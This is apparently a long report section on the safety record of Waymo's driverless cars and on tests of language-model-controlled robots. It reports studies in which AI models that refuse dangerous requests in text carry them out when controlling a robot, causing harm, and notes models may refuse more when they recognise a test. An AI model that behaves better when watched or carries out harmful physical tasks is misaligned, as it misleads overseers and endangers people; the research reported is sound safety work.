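| Candour | Not a cause the NTSB identified | Left out the dragging | Yes |

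A light curtain around a factory robot can fail to detect an arm, but it does not need to identify the arm or predict its movement. If the robot stops, it normally does not need to move again until someone restarts it. The perception and fallback failures in both crashes arose from tasks that are unnecessary when a machine is fenced off and can safely stay stopped.

The other causes are familiar from factories and power stations. An engineer would immediately recognise the mistake of disconnecting a press's guard because it interfered with a new control system, and asking a worker to watch the press instead. A press manufacturer can also leave an embarrassing fact out of an accident report. Such failures are more dangerous with self-driving cars because the people at risk include strangers who cannot see which safeguards the company has removed.

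### Mechanisms without rates

An investigation can show in detail how a crash happened, but not how often the same fault occurs. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB does not say how often the software lost track of a pedestrian without hitting anyone. Cruise's car caused the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, a first injury after five million miles is compatible with a rate between about one per 1.4 million miles and one per 200 million.

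Warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable", and Uber should have expected jaywalkers. But Uber would not have foreseen this failure from its earlier incidents, because in most of them other vehicles hit the test cars.

Oversimplified accounts of these accidents persist partly because few people read the investigations. Luu compared five news stories with the Quinn Emanuel report and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it. A company that blames the Tempe crash only on the distracted operator might install a better driver camera and still have software that discards a pedestrian's path.

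## Records from vehicles and robots in service

Measuring how often a driverless fleet crashes requires records from millions of miles of driving. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nearly all the evidence on driverless cars' crash rates comes from Waymo's fleet.

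### Crash rates on city streets

Waymo researchers wrote the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles, sorts crashes into 11 types, and derives its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

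Waymo has since applied the same method to its record up to June 2026, again leaving out freeways:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row is based on about three crashes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 9 crashes. Even the upper limit is far below the roughly 58 crashes that human drivers would have had.

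Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both steps are reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data so that outsiders can check them. In San Francisco, this gives a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. An independent study that made neither adjustment, and included Oakland and other surrounding areas, found a rate of 1.27.

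*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They judged 78% of the crashes too minor to report. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

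Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). Even in San Francisco, with the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate was about 76% below the human rate.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this analysis too, but insurance claims do not depend on anyone calling the police.

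The results for cyclists are less certain. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, when human drivers would have had about 2.5, but the confidence interval is so wide that the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's longer record is more informative, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists against an expected 65. Nearly half of the 64 crashed cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept this as a real benefit, provided that robotaxis do not add enough traffic to cancel it out.

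The most serious criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. The UN rules set a higher standard, requiring a system to be at least as good as a competent and careful driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

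### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet can go a long time without one by luck. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before an absence of deaths meant much. If deaths happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. The chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so

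*m* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driving this far without a death would show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If there were one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Showing that the cars are five times safer than human drivers would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

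Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers on comparable streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times for every 50 million. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance as Waymo.

By June 2026 Waymo's vehicles had driven almost 275 million miles, but that is not enough to establish whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes crashes on fast rural roads, which robotaxis rarely use. The total also covers many versions of the software, and a new version can behave worse than the last.

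### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but the crash comparisons exclude freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into places where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

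Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

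A closed lane is outside the car's operational design domain, so the car needs a rule that keeps it out whenever the signs or cones leave any doubt about whether the lane is open. The car should break that rule only to avoid an imminent collision. The company also needs a rule for the fleet that routes other cars away once one has entered a closure, until a person has checked. Three cars entering the same closure suggests that Waymo had no such rule for its fleet, or that it worked too slowly.

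The third missing requirement is a test for returning to service. Waymo decided for itself that its fixes were good enough, and further incursions followed. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Staged closures would be one way to provide it, especially if someone other than Waymo chose the layout.

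### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to another software rule, against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes classified the waiting car as obstructing the school bus and drove the car on to clear the way.

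As with the exercise robot's exceptions, each rule was sensible, but the wrong one took priority. The obstruction rule had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. A release that reached most of the fleet in September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the cars started to misjudge when they were in the way. Waymo therefore needed a firm ranking of the two rules and a set of tests covering every traffic duty, for engineers to repeat after any software change, even one that seems unrelated to buses.

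Waymo updated its 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. According to School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations occurred after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Because the update did not reach every car until 17 November, some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

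On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is investigating another Waymo case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

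The car had behaved more safely before it asked for help. A remote assistant should be able to make a car more cautious at any time, but one mistaken answer should not be enough to end a stop that protects children. The car could wait until the bus moves off or its own cameras show that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded. A second person could review the rare case of a bus that has broken down and can't move.

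Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The design lacked a requirement that the cars stop before the water whenever the software could not determine its depth.

### How one assistant serves many cars

Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that a car sends a specific question and can accept or reject the answer. The typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. These figures exclude the time the assistant needs to answer.

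About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need such help, and none disclosed it. His office has called on NHTSA to investigate.

One assistant for every 43 cars can work well when the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. Then 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour, they send only 50 requests a minute, and an assistant is nearly always free. But if 700 cars ask within the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Doubling the staff would only cut that wait to two and a half minutes.

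On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves.

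The power cut overwhelmed the system because hundreds of cars sent the same request at once. A company can plan staffing for independent requests, but a blackout, an earthquake or a faulty software release affects many cars together. Each car therefore needs a safe default for when no answer comes, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop or pulling over before reaching it. The company should also be able to send one answer to the whole fleet when many cars make the same request. Waymo's later update moves toward this by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts. A company could test such measures by simulating a blackout and measuring how long the slowest requests take to be answered.

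### Clearing the way for emergency crews

During a power cut, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymo's cars were obstructing emergency vehicles and asked the company to remove them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). He also wanted a direct line to the company during such events. After robotaxis blocked first responders in Texas, the state adopted rules requiring robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

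California's new rules require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and let officials electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores such an order may have its permit restricted or suspended.

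In two minutes, a car can cover a kilometre at 30 km/h on a clear street, but not if it is stuck in traffic or a fire hose lies across the road. Emergency crews therefore also need someone who can move a car that will not move by itself. At Waymo, only an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents can do that remotely, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The missing requirement is a separate channel for emergency orders that still works when the ordinary queue is full and the mobile network is overloaded.

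### Deaths and injuries from robots at work

Much less has been recorded about robots than about vehicles. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. More than three quarters involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, when a worker has to go inside the fence that normally keeps people out. Most of these deaths therefore involve the older problem of preventing a machine from starting while someone is within its reach.

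The figures provide little evidence about the risk from robots that choose their own routes among people, because few such robots existed for most of those 26 years. The figures are also counts of deaths. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many hours people spent near each kind of robot, the equivalent of the mileage that Waymo publishes. The logs that European law will require from 2027 won't fill this gap, because manufacturers need not publish them.

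### What crash reports leave out

The incursions on Route 101 and the early school bus cases involved no collisions, so they don't count toward a crash rate. A fleet could pass a stopped school bus every day and still have a low crash rate until it hit a child. People learned about these cases from Waymo's monitoring, police citations, a camera on a bus and a video posted online. None of these sources covers a whole city, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

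Crash counts also miss harm that a vehicle causes without contact. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles. This is fair to both sides, but if a robotaxi stops in a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison excludes that crash.

The federal reports contain many duplicates because several companies can report the same crash and each may send updates. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records. Companies can also black out parts of their descriptions, and a few blacked out all of the text. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for damage in June 2025, so a drop in reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes. The reports also don't show whether a person steered the car remotely or only gave advice, which matters for deciding who was responsible.

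Because companies do not have to publish mileage, researchers cannot calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. If rear-end crashes make up an unusually large share of one fleet's crashes, engineers know what to investigate, but the fleet may just have fewer crashes of other kinds. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, which would solve the problem with little effort.

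### Whether a better average excuses a new kind of failure

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). His case is strong. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three fewer per million miles. If a regulator took the cars off city streets because of a frightening incident and people drove those miles instead, more people would get hurt. Human drivers also make the same mistakes, as the other five vehicles in Austin showed.

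The people who benefit from an improvement in average safety may not be the people who bear the new risk. A road worker behind a row of cones gains little from safer intersections downtown, but relies on vehicles to stay out of the closed lane. Every car running the same software version can also repeat the same mistake. A fine for passing a stopped school bus may teach one human driver a lesson, but other drivers have to learn it separately. A company can correct its whole fleet within days, so it has less excuse for letting a known failure continue.

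A good average safety record is a reason to keep a service running while engineers fix a fault, but it does not reduce the duty to fix it. Waymo's conduct supports this view. Before Waymo recalled its cars for illegally passing school buses, its safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same, and it still decided on a recall.

California's order stopped driverless cars on freeways, where the failures kept happening and the published crash comparisons do not apply, but let them continue on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is strong. A ban on all driverless driving would have been hard to justify with these figures, as would letting the cars back onto freeways because of their record on city streets.

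## Tests of robots controlled by language models

Household robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's, so most evidence on how safely they follow spoken requests comes from simulations and short laboratory trials. In the newest tests, AI models that recognise a danger when researchers ask about it often cause that danger when they control a robot.

### From a request to a movement

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in text and images and answers in text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes the same inputs but outputs commands for a robot's body. If someone says "put the cup in the sink", software turns the speech into text, and the VLA combines the text with the current camera images to calculate a small movement, such as how far to shift the hand and whether to close the gripper. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.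 VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this training teaches them to decline a command they can carry out.

Some robots divide the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a vision-language model from Google that talks to people and plans the steps of a task, then uses a vision-language-action model (VLA) to carry out each movement. Researchers have also let general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm directly, with simple commands such as "pick" and "place".

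If each command to a robot arm consists of seven numbers, and each number can take 256 values, there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible commands at every step. An engineer can still limit the arm's reach and speed, as with an industrial arm, but cannot list the effects of its movements in every home. For example, closing a microwave door is harmless unless a cat is in the way, and the instruction and the movement may be the same whether or not the cat is there.

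### Recognising danger in words and pictures

Google DeepMind has built a series of tests called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues started the first version with hospital injury reports and ordinary photographs from robots (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They had AI models add hazards to the photographs, such as a small child beside the robot, and write instructions that would be harmful or harmless in each scene. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges about which instructions were undesirable 83.6% of the time.

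The researchers also tested robot constitutions, which are rules in ordinary language that a developer adds before every request. An AI model wrote most of them based on the dangerous scenes, then amended them to handle difficult cases. When it amended Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human, it added the idea of minimising harm. This change is more realistic for a robot that cares for patients, but it leaves more to interpretation.

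The best constitution raised agreement with the human judges to 87.7%. It helped far more when the researchers told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad. In that test, agreement was 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without one. This comparison overstates the constitution's benefit, because the model without one had to answer a different and vaguer question.

The main attraction of a constitution is that people can read and correct it, but the best one was about 298,000 characters long, the length of a book. A shorter one, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, scored 85.8% in the ordinary test. Even a short constitution is less predictable than a set of SLEEC rules, because the model has to interpret it again for each request.

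*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports ASIMOV-2.0 tests of the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. The best model scored 74% when asked how an action would change the risk. In another test, the researchers told models a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

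The researchers also showed the models short videos of accidents and asked them for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for someone walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover a metre.

A robot can also wrong people without injuring them. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues designed tests for direct discrimination in tasks such as choosing how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show and how to help in a rescue or at home. They also proposed tests of whether models recognise unsafe requests in context. They cite an earlier finding that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. Collision tests would not detect a robot that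 stayed farther from some visitors because of their race. An inspector could look for this by repeating a test and changing only the description of the person, as in the paired crash simulations for cars.

### Acting on what the model knows

In all the tests described so far, the model only had to answer a question. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same five dangerous tasks twice, once in text and once with the model controlling a robot. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary. For example, the model was told to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air.

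The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 19% when they saw camera images and controlled the hands of a simulated two-armed robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the text requests but never refused a task on the real robot.

Neither missing information nor the mention of a robot explains the difference. Refusals stayed at 18% in simulation when the researchers told the models what the objects were, and they rose to 84% when a text prompt said that the model controlled a robot and asked only for its plan. The models also rarely reconsidered, and only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun. The drop in refusals is too large to dismiss, but the study used only five tasks with one wording for each, so it cannot give a reliable refusal rate for household requests in general.

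Chang and colleagues tested a wider range of hazards, with 91 dangerous scenes on a simulated tabletop. The only safe response in each was to leave the task undone. Twelve vision-language models first judged whether each instruction was risky, then controlled an arm in the same scenes. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Judged the task risky | Refused while acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
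| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The first column may overstate how well the models recognize danger, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous scenes. A model that called every scene risky would have scored 100%. The simulator has no fire or heat, so "harm" means that the robot produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a burner that is switched on.

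A robot can also have a low harm rate because it is bad at its tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it failed at almost everything it tried. The VLAs had the same problem. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of episodes at first, and in 34.6% after further training on harmless demonstrations made it better at the tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs each dangerous scene with a safe one that requires the same movements, so a robot that cannot do the task gets no credit for avoiding harm.

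Safety training has not yet solved the problem. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that covers harmful instructions and collisions with people's hands, also introduced a safety-trained version of π0.5. In Chang's scenes, this model caused harm in 20.9% of episodes and never refused.

In about half of the harmful episodes, the vision-language models never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. The basic instructions in the experiment did not mention safety, so developers can improve on this. A reminder that the people and animals were living beings is worth including but not sufficient on its own. Across all twelve models, it raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

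### "Hand me the knife"

No model refuses reliably, so designers want other protections around it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that Google DeepMind combines traditional physical safety measures with AI safety methods. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but have not built, a physically separate "safety brain", related to the ethical governor, that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's motors. A fuller design would combine refusal by the model, a stop that bypasses the model, and a separate limiter on force, speed and distance.

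When someone in a kitchen asks a wheeled robot to hand them a knife, the language model controlling it has to work out who is asking and what is going on. It can agree if an adult is chopping onions, but it should refuse a small child, or an adult who is shouting at someone. It should also look for a safer way to help, such as putting the knife on the counter with the handle towards the person. Because models tend to check for danger only once, the software should make the model check again before the robot lets go of the knife, in case a child has come in.

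The limiter is a much simpler program with its own processor and sensors, and it restricts the arm whatever the model commands. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the limiter takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and the arm then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The arm travels about 11 centimetres and takes 0.55 seconds to stop. A hand reaching for the knife at 1.5 metres per second covers about 83 centimetres in that time. The limiter must therefore begin responding when the hand is still about 94 centimetres from the blade. A direct handover at that speed is impossible, so the robot should put the knife down and move its arm away before the person reaches for it.

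A robot that limits its force can still cut someone, because a blade concentrates that force on a small area. A push of 20 newtons from a padded hand might spread over 4 square centimetres. The same push produces 2,000 times the pressure along 2 centimetres of a blade's edge that is a hundredth of a millimetre wide. An industrial installer assesses an arm together with its tool, but a home robot changes tools whenever it picks something up. If the limiter relies on the main model to identify a knife, one mistake can defeat both protections. The limiter is safer if it treats every held object as sharp.

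The stop should be a physical button connected to the motor controllers. A spoken "stop" is also useful, but it cannot replace the button because it depends on the speech software and perhaps on the model. The designer also has to decide what happens to the knife. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) points out that dropping an object and holding it both interrupt a task but have different physical consequences. The gripper should stay closed when it loses power, because opening would drop the knife near someone's feet. A two-legged robot would also have to keep its balance when stopped.

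The limiter and the button give little protection against harms such as poisoning, which a robot can cause without moving fast or touching anyone. Nobody may notice in time to press the button. In Chang's tests, models refused only 6.7% of the tasks that created a risk of poisoning, such as putting medicine within a baby's reach, and caused harm in 61.1%. Until models improve, a home robot should not handle medicines or cleaning products unless an adult has approved that particular task.

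### Strangers in the living room

Among other things, one of Google DeepMind's newer tests, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a robot asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking is sensible, but in a home the helper may be a company employee who can see through the robot's cameras. That employee might see a bedroom, a bank statement or a child in the bath, while a robotaxi's remote assistant mostly sees streets.

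Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, recommend putting a humanoid's cameras at about human eye level, on a turning neck. This helps the robot work with people, but it would also give a remote operator much the same view as a guest standing in the room. They also observe that a human-like appearance leads people to attribute understanding and intentions to the machine. A visitor might therefore assume that the robot itself is watching when a stranger is watching through its cameras.

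The buyer can agree to remote viewing only for themselves, not for a plumber, a neighbour or a visiting nurse. The robot should therefore show a light and make an announcement when a remote operator connects, and keep the operator out unless someone at home has approved that session and any visitors have agreed. The household should be able to close off rooms permanently. The operator's commands must also pass through the limiter, because a video delay of a few tenths of a second can be dangerous when the robot is holding a knife.

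Running the models inside the robot would keep more images in the house. Parada says Google's On-Device 2 model can work without an internet connection. However, Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower on safety, so a family might get more privacy but a robot that is worse at recognising danger. A compromise is to use the local model for routine chores and have the robot decline any task the model classifies as doubtful, instead of automatically sending pictures out.

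Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, including a guest who has never used it and a child who presses the button for fun. An unnecessary stop does little harm if the robot keeps hold of what it is carrying. Only an authorised adult who can see the robot should be able to restart it, and a remote operator should never be able to cancel a stop made by someone in the room. European machinery rules may not settle who can stop or restart the robot, since it is unclear whether they cover a humanoid sold for housework.

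### Company claims and months of use

Hansen and Xu call Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest model and say that it "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby". They do not say how often it fails to stop. They report that the model was wrong by 0.96 seconds on average when asked to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. In 0.96 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says more cautiously that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

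The outside studies did not test the company's robotics model, so they neither confirm nor refute the company's claim. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), that model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most closely related model in Chang's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused 59.3% of the dangerous tasks and caused harm in 31.1%. A specialised model might do much better, but the company should let outsiders test it in scenes of their own design.

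*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The same model might be acceptable in a light tabletop arm but dangerous in a heavy humanoid. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises that the VLA the company introduced in November 2026 can control robots of any shape or size and complete "unexpected" tasks. This versatility makes it harder to test in advance everything a buyer might ask for.

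It is also hard to tell from benchmarks what would happen over months in one home. If a robot got one dangerous request a week and caused harm in 24% of those cases, roughly the rate for Gemini 4 Argon, it would cause harm about 12 times a year. But nobody knows whether one request a week is realistic, because researchers deliberately fill benchmarks with hazards. Dangerous requests could be much rarer in a real home, or more frequent in one with a toddler.

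Each of Chang's episodes also began with a fresh scene and allowed the model at most 20 rounds of decisions, so the tests did not cover changes that happen over months of use. In that time, a camera lens gets greasy, an update changes the software, and people who watched the robot closely in the first week start leaving it alone with the baby. Sun and colleagues add that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, so refusal rates in ordinary use could be lower. To show how robots perform in ordinary use, manufacturers would have to publish their robots' working hours and every injury, emergency stop and remote intervention. They could do so without sending any video out of the house.
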